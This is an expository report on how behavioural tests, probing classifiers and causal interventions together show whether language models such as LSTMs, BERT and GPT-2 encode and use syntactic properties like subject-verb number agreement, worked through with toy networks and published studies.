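# Behavioural tests, probes and causal interventions as combined evidence about syntax in language models

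## What the three kinds of evidence are

Syntax is the system of rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context by training on raw text, without being given these rules. Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that large models still hardly ever make grammatical mistakes. Their fluency alone doesn't show whether they have learned grammatical structure or a very large stock of word patterns.

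Researchers have collected three kinds of evidence about syntax in language models. Behavioural evidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns or the text it produces. Representational evidence shows that a grammatical property can be read from the numbers the model computes internally on the way to its output. Functional evidence shows that the model uses those numbers, because changing them changes the output. "Functional" here refers only to this causal role.

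### Networks, layers and hidden states

Every unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input to the next. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them, as Linzen and Baroni explain in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020). The network receives text such as "the children went outside to", with no subject or verb marked, and computes a probability for each word that might follow. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that *play*, the word that came next in the text, would get a higher probability next time.

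Neural networks compute with numbers, so a language model first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. (Many models split rarer words into pieces, but this matters little here.) Each layer of the network then revises that vector using the surrounding words. A word's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

Three designs recur in this research. One is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads a sentence from left to right and updates a hidden state after every word. Any information it keeps about a subject must remain in that state until it reaches the verb. Learned "gates" control how much of the state each new word overwrites.

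Transformers use self-attention as their central mechanism instead of a running state. For each word, self-attention takes a weighted average of the vectors of the words it can reach, so information can pass from a subject to a distant verb in one step. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received instead of replacing it, which lets information persist through many layers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Left-to-right transformers, such as GPT-2, predict each word from only the words before it. BERT is a transformer that uses the words on both sides, and it is trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence.

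Whether a model reads only left to right or in both directions, as BERT does, affects what an experiment can find. The hidden state of a word that precedes the subject can contain the subject's grammatical number in BERT, but not in a left-to-right model. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that 30 per cent of the results concern BERT alone, and 58 per cent concern BERT and its variants. Only 13 per cent of the studies compared the two types of transformer.

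### Why agreement became the standard test

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, but replacing *are* with *is* makes it ungrammatical. The verb has to agree with *keys*, even though *cabinet* is right next to it, because "to the cabinet" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "the keys to the cabinet", and the head of the larger phrase, *keys*, determines the verb's number. Linguists call this arrangement of phrases within phrases hierarchical structure. It is abstract, and word order does not always reveal it. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, give the classic example "she saw the man with the telescope", whose words can be grouped in two ways, each with a different meaning.

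Number agreement is the rule that a verb form matches the singular or plural of the noun that governs it. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2023), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, call the governing noun the cue and the verb form the target, and this report uses the same terms. In *the keys to the cabinet are*, *keys* is the cue, *are* is the target, and *cabinet* is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that stands between them. Attractors cause errors in people too, and psycholinguists were studying those errors by the early 1990s.

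Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made subject-verb agreement the field's standard test, though Jeffrey Elman had used it on earlier networks in 1989. They gave an LSTM a sentence up to the verb and had it choose whether the verb should be singular or plural. The test was appealing partly because the verb in the original text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to annotate anything. Wikipedia yielded about 1.35 million test problems.

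The better reason is that attractors separate two explanations of success: the network may use grammatical structure, or it may use a surface heuristic, meaning a rule that relies on word order or frequency instead. In most sentences, both give the same answer. When Linzen and colleagues reduced the input to its common nouns, a network still chose correctly in almost 96 per cent of cases, because the subject is so often the last noun before the verb. But "match the nearest noun" fails whenever the nearest noun is an attractor. In such sentences the LSTM erred in 6.5 per cent of cases with singular subjects and 5.4 per cent with plural ones. These rates were several times its overall rate of 0.83 per cent, but far below the 100 per cent that the heuristic would produce.

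This LSTM was explicitly trained to choose between singular and plural verbs. An LSTM trained only to predict words did far worse, though better language models later closed much of the gap.

### Behaviour: which sentence is more probable

Most behavioural tests of syntax use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. The score is the share of pairs in which the grammatical member gets the higher probability:

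$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[P(s_i^{+}) > P(s_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_i^{+}$ is the grammatical sentence of pair $i$, $s_i^{-}$ is the ungrammatical one, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

In the keys and cabinet example, the two sentences are identical up to the verb, so we only need to compare the probabilities of the verb forms. A hypothetical model that assigns a probability of 0.06 to *are* and 0.02 to *is* after "The keys to the cabinet" passes this item because *are* is more probable. With BERT, the experimenter hides only the verb, leaving "on the table" visible, and compares the probabilities of the two forms in the gap. Many papers report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, so a model passes if the correct form has the lower value.

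Comparing whole sentences works in more cases, since some violations cannot be located in a single word, but it adds some noise. A model might prefer "The cats are numerous" to "The cats is numerous" only because *numerous* is a likely word after *are*. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) give this example in *BLiMP*. They tried both ways of scoring and found broadly similar results on average, with differences for particular models and constructions.

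A challenge set is a collection of test sentences built so that a particular grammatical rule decides the right answer, and BLiMP is the best-known one for English. Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items marked for their grammatical features. This produced 67 groups of 1,000 minimal pairs, covering 12 phenomena from agreement to the limits on forming questions. Long sentences and rare words have low probabilities whatever their grammar, so the two sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one.

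Warstadt and colleagues then had 20 people judge five pairs from each group, and kept a group only if the majority chose the intended answer on at least four of the five, which ruled out two groups. Overall, the majority agreed with the labels 96.4 per cent of the time. Individuals agreed 88.6 per cent of the time, which is the fairer benchmark for a single model. GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent. A model that counted sequences of up to five words scored 61.2 per cent, so local word statistics are not enough to do well. Models have since improved, and in the results Graichen and colleagues gathered, the best transformer matches or beats people in 7 of 11 categories, though the typical model remains much weaker on questions and quantifiers than on agreement.

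Behavioural tests usually compare probabilities instead of asking the model outright whether a sentence is correct. Some researchers have asked, and Millière reports that three versions of GPT-3 did poorly. Language models did well on most of the same material when another team arranged it in minimal pairs and compared probabilities. Answering in words also requires understanding what "grammatical" means, which is a separate ability.

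### Representation: what a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from hidden states. The simplest common version is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

The hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ comes from the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The probe multiplies each number in $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight from $\mathbf{w}$, sums the products and adds a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of a label such as "plural". The researcher fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on many correctly labelled sentences, then tests the probe on sentences not used in the fitting.

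In the running example, *cabinet* is singular, but the verb that follows has to be plural. Suppose the hidden state of *cabinet* consists of just two numbers, (1.5, −0.5), and the probe has learned the weights (2, 1) and a constant of 0. The weighted sum is 2.5, and $\sigma(2.5)$ is about 0.92, so the probe predicts "plural". If probes do this reliably on new sentences with attractors, the hidden state of *cabinet* carries the grammatical number of a different word at the point where the model has to predict the verb.

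Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers typically train separate probes for different layers, and often for different positions. They also probe for relations between words, for example by joining the hidden states of *keys* and *are* end to end and training a classifier to recognise that *keys* is the subject of *are*. Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that reported where in the network probes for syntax worked best, and the most common answer was the middle layers.

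High accuracy establishes that later parts of the model could use the information. Whether they do is a matter for interventions.

### Function: what changes when the state changes

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal computation, made to see how the output changes. Its effect is the output after the change minus the output before it:

$$\text{effect} = m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}, \qquad m = \log P(\textit{are}\mid C) - \log P(\textit{is}\mid C)$$

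$C$ is the context, "The keys to the cabinet", and $m$ measures how strongly the model favours *are* over *is*. With the earlier invented probabilities, 0.06 and 0.02, $m$ is about 1.1. Suppose a researcher edits the hidden state of *cabinet*, changing the 1.5 to −1.5, so that the same probe gives "singular". If the model's probabilities for *are* and *is* then swap, $m$ falls to −1.1 and the effect is −2.2. This would mean the model was using that part of the state to choose the verb. An effect near zero would suggest that it was not, or that it also stored the same information elsewhere.

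An edited state of this kind, which encodes a different value of one property, is a counterfactual representation. Another kind of intervention, ablation, removes or zeroes a unit, a direction in the space of hidden states, or a connection. Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another, for instance from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet". Li and colleagues cut connections by preventing the verb from drawing on chosen earlier words. In one of their French examples, hiding one word from the verb changed a preference of 2.4 for the right form into a preference of 1.8 for the wrong form, an effect of −4.2.

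Studies use different quantities for $m$. Some use the drop in accuracy over a whole challenge set. Patching studies often divide the effect by the gap between the two original runs, so a value of 1 means the copied state restored the whole difference.

Experimenters can also combine probes and interventions by using a probe to locate the pattern of activity that goes with a property, then erasing or altering that pattern. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends this procedure.

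### Where the scheme comes from

Much of this division comes from the study of people and animals. Linguists have long inferred what speakers know from which sentences they accept, without access to the brain, and psycholinguists built controlled experiments on the same principle. Probing resembles a technique in neuroscience in which a classifier is trained to identify what a person is looking at or doing from a pattern of brain activity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares ablation to brain damage in patients and to lesions that experimenters make in animals. Networks are much easier to study than brains because a researcher can record every unit after every word and alter one unit without directly changing the others.

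The names and boundaries vary between authors. Li and colleagues distinguish challenge sets, linguistic probes and causal approaches, citing two surveys from 2020 for the division, and combine all three in a single study. Millière's division into behavioural, probing and interventional studies is nearly the same. Kulmizev and Nivre clearly separate behaviour from representation, but their third paradigm is performance on practical language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, when researchers scramble the word order or give the model syntactic trees. This is also evidence from output, so it does not establish what causal role hidden states play.

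The phrase "three levels" can refer to different schemes. The more recent *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) measures behaviour, probe accuracy and, between the two, the results of applying the model's own output step to its intermediate layers. By the definitions used here, that intermediate measure is representational, since it reads hidden states without changing them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which classify explanations rather than evidence. They separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical or numerical parts that carry out the procedure.

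The label "mechanistic" is the most likely to mislead. Graichen and colleagues adopt Millière's classification but call the last group "mechanistic", and they include in it studies that inspect a model's components without altering them. Only 19 per cent of all the studies in their review used interventions.

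## Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Behavioural tests, probes and causal interventions can each give a positive result when the conclusion a researcher draws from it is false, and a negative result when that conclusion is true. This is easier to see in an invented network small enough to work through by hand.

The network takes in a sentence up to the verb and then chooses between *is*, *are*, *was* and *were*. Its hidden state at that point has three numbers:

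$$\mathbf{h} = (h_1, h_2, h_3), \qquad h_1 = h_2 = n, \qquad h_3 = t$$

Here $n$ is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and $t$ is +1 for the present tense and −1 for the past. The network therefore holds two copies of the subject's number. Its output uses only the second copy, through the rule $m = 2h_2$, where $m$ is again the log probability of *are* minus that of *is*. With a plural subject $m$ is 2, so *are* is about seven times as likely as *is*. Tense depends on $h_3$ in the same way, independently of number.

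### A score does not identify the rule

Suppose a test set has 100 sentences, 10 of which have an attractor just before the verb. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun fails on those 10 and scores 90 per cent. A network that makes the verb agree with its subject but slips at random on one sentence in ten also scores about 90. The two can be told apart by their scores on the attractor sentences, where the first network gets none of the 10 right and the second gets about nine. Kulmizev and Nivre distrust aggregate scores for a related reason, that averaging over many constructions treats syntax as a single thing.

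The usual remedy is to add sentences on which the heuristic fails. One common design pairs "The keys to the cabinet" with "The key to the cabinets" and requires the right verb after both. This rules out a blanket preference for *are*, but a model could still pass by matching the verb to the first noun. That rule fails only on phrases like "the cabinet that the keys open", where *open* agrees with the second noun. Any finite set of items is consistent with some rule of this sort, though the remaining rules get more contrived as the set grows.

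Probes and interventions have the same problem. If the network stored the number of the nearest noun in $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead of the number of the subject, a probe for subject number would still be right on all 90 sentences without an attractor, because the two numbers are the same in those sentences. Reversing both copies would also switch the verb. Behavioural tests, probes and interventions would therefore all give positive results on these sentences, even though the network never identifies the subject.

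### What a probe's accuracy measures

In the original network, which does store the subject's number, a probe trained on $h_1$ alone is perfectly accurate. Yet deleting $h_1$ does not change the output, which depends only on $h_2$. Training the probe on the whole state would not reveal this, because the two copies are always equal and the probe does equally well using either or both. Information can be present without having any role. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age that the tree does not use.

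Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this situation experimentally in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had singular subjects. Subject number never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell singular from plural subjects in other sentences. The probe scored 78.9 per cent on the final state of a bidirectional LSTM, compared with 81.5 per cent when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing.

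The networks started with pretrained word vectors, which account for part of this. In a separate comparison on the full training data, starting with random vectors instead lowered the score for subject number from 71.8 to 67.5 per cent, still well above chance. In a synthetic test, the networks even encoded a property that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise.

These results call for caution because the filter that picked out singular subjects agreed with the standard probing labels only 87.8 per cent of the time, so it probably let through some plural subjects. The models tested were also not language models. Predicting the next word rewards keeping track of number, so a language model probably has some use for it, but a particular layer or position can still hold a copy that the model doesn't use.

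A probe can also succeed by doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that *dog* might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

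$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. These are the results for its first layer:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

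The large hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point and greatly increases the probe's capacity to memorise. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). On the first task, the linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One likely reason is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

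Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents them as the baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a different confound, a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers studied in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat that control.

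Selectivity, as measured by control tasks, can be misleading, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random labels and so appeared to be the least selective of those compared, while other tests in the same study indicated the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which hidden states encode. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states contain no information about the labels.

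Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that a hidden state $R$ reveals about a linguistic label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the state is known. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so on this view the best probe is simply the most accurate one, however complex. Then comes an awkward theorem. Let $S$ be the sentence:

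$$I(T;S) \;\geq\; I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \;\geq\; I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) \;=\; I(T;S)$$

Processing can lose information but cannot add any, so BERT's hidden states contain at most as much information about syntax as the string of words they were computed from. If BERT gives every sentence a different set of hidden states, then some function recovers the sentence from them. Applying that function is also processing, so the string contains at most as much information about syntax as the hidden states. The two amounts are therefore equal. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, provided that it also keeps sentences distinct.

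Representations can differ in how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it is wide enough. Ease of extraction also mattered in their own experiments, which compared multilingual BERT with word vectors that ignore context in eleven languages. They found more information about parts of speech in BERT for only five languages, and for several others the estimate for BERT was lower. The true values cannot be lower, so the shortfall reflects what a probe learned from limited data.

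The theorem is sound, but it weakens the case for probing less than it first seems to. The proof requires only that a decoder exists, whereas the later layers of a model are a fixed set of operations and can use a property only if those operations can extract it. A successful linear probe shows that a very simple operation can extract the property. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, despite the advice to use the most accurate one, at least when the question is what the model could use.

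Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since it is part of learning a language. For agreement, the choice of items can largely prevent memorisation from helping a probe. If *cabinet* follows singular and plural subjects equally often, a probe that memorises one label for *cabinet* can be no more than 50 per cent accurate on that word.

### What interventions miss and what they overstate

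Deleting $h_1$ from the invented network had no effect, and it was correct to conclude that the output does not use $h_1$. Two other networks with the same hidden state show why that conclusion could be wrong elsewhere. In the summing network, the output adds the copies. In the saturating network, the output depends only on the sign of the sum, which is +1, −1 or 0. The table gives $m$ for a plural subject.

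| Change to the state | One-copy network, $m = 2h_2$ | Summing network, $m = h_1 + h_2$ | Saturating network, $m = 2\,\text{sign}(h_1 + h_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse both | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Without an intervention, the three networks give the same output for every sentence, and any probe gives the same results on all three. In the summing network, *are* still scores higher after either copy is deleted, so a researcher who records only which verb scores higher sees no effect and wrongly concludes that the network does not use the copy. Recording $m$ would reveal the effect, because deleting one copy halves it. In the saturating network, even $m$ stays the same until both copies are deleted. Researchers studying temporarily ambiguous sentences have found comparable redundancy in real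 models.

The opposite error comes from changing too much. For a present-tense sentence with a singular subject, the one-copy network gives *is* a probability of 0.78. Deleting all three values in the state makes the four verb forms equally likely, at 0.25 each, and accuracy drops sharply. This shows that the state matters, but not that grammatical number does. Even a smaller deletion can mislead. Deleting $h_2$ erases number and leaves *is* and *are* at 0.44 each, while deleting $h_3$ erases tense and leaves *is* and *was* at 0.44 each. A researcher who measured only the probability of *is* could not tell these two deletions apart.

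### Eight patterns of results

Each of the three methods can give a positive or negative result, so there are eight possible patterns. In the table below, a plus for behaviour means the model chooses the right verb on attractor sentences. A plus for the probe means it identifies the subject's number better than suitable controls do, and a plus for the intervention means altering a chosen part of the state shifts the verb choice as predicted. Where the probe fails, the intervention has to be one that doesn't rely on it, such as patching in a state from another sentence.

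| Behaviour | Probe | Intervention | What the pattern supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | The model stores the subject's number there and uses it | It stores something that goes with subject number in these items; the edit changed another property too |
| + | + | − | The readable copy is idle | A second copy compensates; the edit missed the form the model uses |
| + | − | + | The model uses number in a form the probe cannot read | The probe had too little data; the edit disturbed something else |
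| + | − | − | The right answer comes from elsewhere in the model, or from a heuristic | Both methods looked at the wrong layer or word |
| − | + | + | The model stores and uses number, but another influence outweighs it | Rare words or odd content lowered the score; the edit produced an abnormal state |
| − | + | − | Number is available, but the model does not use it for this choice | The probe learned the task itself; a backup hid the effect |
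| − | − | + | This part of the state affects the verb but holds something other than subject number | The probe was too weak; the edit did general damage |
| − | − | − | Nothing suggests that the model follows the rule | Faulty items, a weak probe and the wrong layer together |

Six of the eight patterns are dissociations, in which two kinds of evidence conflict. Some are more informative than agreement would be. Suppose the one-copy network's output also depended on the nearest noun's number, $a$, so that $m = 2h_2 + 3a$. After a plural subject and a singular attractor, $m$ is −1 and the network picks the wrong verb. A probe can still decode the subject's number from the state, and reversing $h_2$ lowers $m$ by 4, as predicted. The error comes from how the output combines the two nouns' numbers, which no accuracy score would reveal.

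If half the test sentences contain attractors, only the intervention gives a positive result for the network that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun. The network chooses the right verb half the time and a probe for subject number performs at chance, but altering the network's internal state still changes which verb it chooses.

Combining the methods helps because a rival explanation of one result can usually be tested against another. An unused copy of the syntactic information in the model would fit both a good behavioural score and a successful probe, but altering that copy should not change the output. General damage from an intervention would explain a change in the output, but not a consistent shift from *are* to *is*. The one rival explanation that the three methods together do not rule out is a confound in the sentences themselves.

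### What convergence requires

Three positive results from different studies support the top row of the table only if they concern the same model. The one-copy and summing networks are indistinguishable by behaviour and by probe, but deleting $h_1$ affects them differently, so an intervention on one cannot stand in for a missing intervention on the other.

The different kinds of evidence also have to come from the same items, or at least from items with the same structure. A probe that works on simple sentences may be detecting the number of the only noun in the sentence. If the behavioural test then uses sentences with attractors, the two results are about different properties.

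Researchers need to decide which property they are looking for before they search a model's hidden states, because a search that large can turn up matches by chance. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 768 values, or 9,216 in all. If none of them were related to grammatical number, testing each one separately with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still flag about 460. A search is fine as a first step, but any candidates it finds must then pass a test on new sentences.

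Finally, the effect of an intervention should go in the predicted direction. Changing plural to singular should raise the probability of *is* relative to *are*, without changing the relative probability of *is* and *was*. A random edit of the same size should have a much smaller effect. These checks are needed because erasure methods such as amnesic probing can remove more than their target, and an edit with too few constraints can push a model towards almost any output.

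### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns a standard from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests of this kind. Under this standard, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, but does not claim they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

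A successful probe on new sentences meets the information criterion. Use requires an intervention $a$ on the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(\mathbf{h}))\big) > H\big(g_Z(\mathbf{h})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(\mathbf{h})\,\|\,g_Y(a(\mathbf{h}))\big) \approx 0$$

An edit to a model's representations should meet two conditions. First, it should make probes $g_Z$ for the target property less certain, including every successful probe that plausibly decodes the property as the rest of the model does. Second, it should barely change the predictions of probes $g_Y$ for every other property. If the output then gets worse in an expected way, the model uses the information. For example, an edit that takes a model from 99 per cent *is* and 1 per cent *are* to an even split is evidence about number, but one that yields 99 per cent *was* and 1 per cent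 *were* is not, because it changes only the tense.

These conditions solve most of the problems in the invented networks. A probe can still decode number from $h_2$ with the same certainty after $h_1$ is deleted, so the deletion does not count as removing number from the whole state. The null result in the summing network is therefore not evidence against use.

The misrepresentation criterion concerns errors. Harding imagines that BERT, trained to judge grammaticality, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that someone blames this on its treating *waltzes* as a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the state so that probes classify *waltzes* as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The information a state carries is not enough to show that it misrepresents something. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who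 reaches left for an object on the right, though their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion. Someone who systematically misreads an accurate map of Toronto will get lost, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well if they stay on them. So a correct representation need not explain success, and a misrepresentation need not explain failure. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task, when a map should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. This second objection matters more for syntax. If a model stores the subject's number as such, the same edit should work across several constructions, which researchers can test. Repairing a state after an agreement error is still a useful experiment, whatever one thinks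 of misrepresentation in general.

The phrase "every other property" raises another difficulty. On the original 100 sentences, the nearest-noun network passes all three tests for subject number if nobody controls for the number of the nearest noun. A probe is right 90 per cent of the time, removing the stored number makes the verb choice worse, and on the 10 attractor sentences, "correcting" the stored number to match the subject repairs the verb. The second condition would block the conclusion that the network represents subject number, but only if the nearest noun's number is on the list of properties to hold constant. Harding accepts that any real experiment controls for a finite list, and that where two properties cannot be separated, it may be indeterminate which one the model represents. The criteria do not supply this list, so it has to come from linguistic theory and a good stock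 of heuristics.

### CALM and the measurement of competence

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, try to put a single number on the combined standard. Their framework, CALM, starts from a causal graph of the task that states which properties should determine the answer. For choosing between *is* and *are*, the subject's number should matter, and an inserted phrase such as "a genus of apes" should not. Competence is the expected agreement between the model $M$ and the graph $G$ under interventions:

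$$C(M \mid G) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\; S\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(z)),\, G(x \mid \text{do}(z))\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $\text{do}(z)$ sets properties in the hidden state to chosen values, and $S$ scores how similar the two predictions are, from 0 to 1. A competent model changes its answer when a relevant property changes and keeps it otherwise.

Davies and colleagues tested word meaning rather than syntax, using 14 tasks in which BERT or its variant RoBERTa fills in a missing word. Each task depends on one relation, such as being a kind of thing or a part of it, and the other 13 relations are irrelevant to it. For each relation, they trained a probe on the final layer and used it to find a small edit to the hidden state that would remove the relation. BERT scored 0.381 for competence and RoBERTa 0.334, while their accuracy was practically the same, at about 0.31. A model whose answers changed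 completely after every edit would have a competence score of 1/14, or 0.07, and Davies and colleagues conclude that both models are far more competent than that.

But 0.07 may be the wrong baseline, and it is not the only one. A model that never changed its answer would fail on the one relevant relation and pass on the other 13, for a score of 13/14, or about 0.93. A model that filled every gap with the word *device* would therefore score far higher than BERT. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the formula used in the experiments ignores whether answers are correct, because it compares a model's answers after an edit with its own answers before it. They also find that the difference between the two models in competence tends to be larger on tasks where the difference in accuracy is larger (a rank correlation of 0.51, p = 0.064), but with 14 tasks that is weak support.

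If the score averaged relevant and irrelevant properties separately, a model that responds to every property and one that responds to none would both get 0.5, and models that distinguish relevant from irrelevant properties would score higher. We would still need a behavioural test, because a model can respond to exactly the right property and give the wrong answer every time.

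## Number agreement in recurrent networks

Number agreement in LSTMs was the first phenomenon that researchers studied with all three methods, in a series of studies between 2016 and 2020. Several of these studies examined the same trained English network, so their results bear directly on one another.

### Behaviour, with and without meaning

Language models did poorly in the first tests of number agreement. Linzen and colleagues trained one LSTM specifically to choose verb forms, and it erred in only 17.6 per cent of sentences with four attractors. An LSTM of the same size trained only to predict words did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion weights did only a little better than this small model, erring in 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor, against 32.6 per cent for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues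 concluded that an LSTM does not learn agreement from word prediction alone.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, challenged this conclusion with a stricter test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could get the verb right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To rule this out, they took sentences in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian with at least three words between cue and target, and made nine nonsense versions of each by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The test also covered agreement other than between subject and verb, as in this example, where *finds* has to match *stays*.

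The LSTMs were trained only to predict words, using about 80 million words of Wikipedia per language. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the five best networks for each language.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
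| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM's accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences than on the original ones, but still far above a baseline that uses word counts. Italian speakers recruited online also found the nonsense harder, scoring 88.4 per cent on it and 94.5 per cent on the original sentences, only two or three points above the LSTM each time.

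The English average is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines two constructions whose accuracy changed in opposite directions. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy dropped from 89.6 to 68.7 per cent. For joined verbs it rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent, apparently because the random replacements removed some ambiguous words, such as *needs*, which can also be a noun. In the first construction, which is the closer of the two to the standard test, the network seems to have relied a good deal on meaning or word frequency.

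Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English LSTM on the earlier Wikipedia problems. It greatly outperformed the Google model and came close to the network trained directly on agreement. They attributed this to careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered. Among the 68 versions they trained for each language, networks that predicted words better also tended to do better on agreement (correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 in absolute value). Word prediction therefore teaches LSTMs agreement at least well enough to handle most attractors.

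Nonsense words remove cues from meaning but leave word order intact. A model that followed the first-noun rule would therefore still get many of these items right, and other researchers had proposed that LSTMs do something similar.

### Reading and repairing the state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined the internal workings of the English network that Gulordava's team had released. The network has two layers of 650 units, and each unit has a memory cell, a running value controlled by gates. In their tests, the network scored 78.1 per cent on the original English sentences and 70.7 per cent on the nonsense sentences, slightly below the published averages.

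Probes were trained to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural from the network's state after each word. The memory cells of the second layer gave the best results. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the sentence, was 91 per cent when the network later chose the correct verb and 65 per cent when it did not.

To find where the errors arose, they used sentences with a fixed layout, with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. They trained a separate probe for each step and tested every probe at every step. If the network stored number in the same form throughout, a probe trained at one step would work at all the others. Probes trained at steps 1 to 5 worked across those steps, but those trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere. The network therefore seems to encode number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable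 form between the subject and the verb.

In sentences that the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the first two steps, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. The network's state probably now carried the attractor's number, rather than having lost information as Giulianelli and colleagues describe. A probe choosing between two answers can only score below 50 per cent by consistently picking the wrong one.

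The early weakness may have little to do with syntax. A network that cannot reliably identify the subject's number from the outset would produce the same pattern. Linzen and colleagues read through 200 of their own network's errors and found that some came from subjects such as *aircraft*, which have the same form in the singular and plural.

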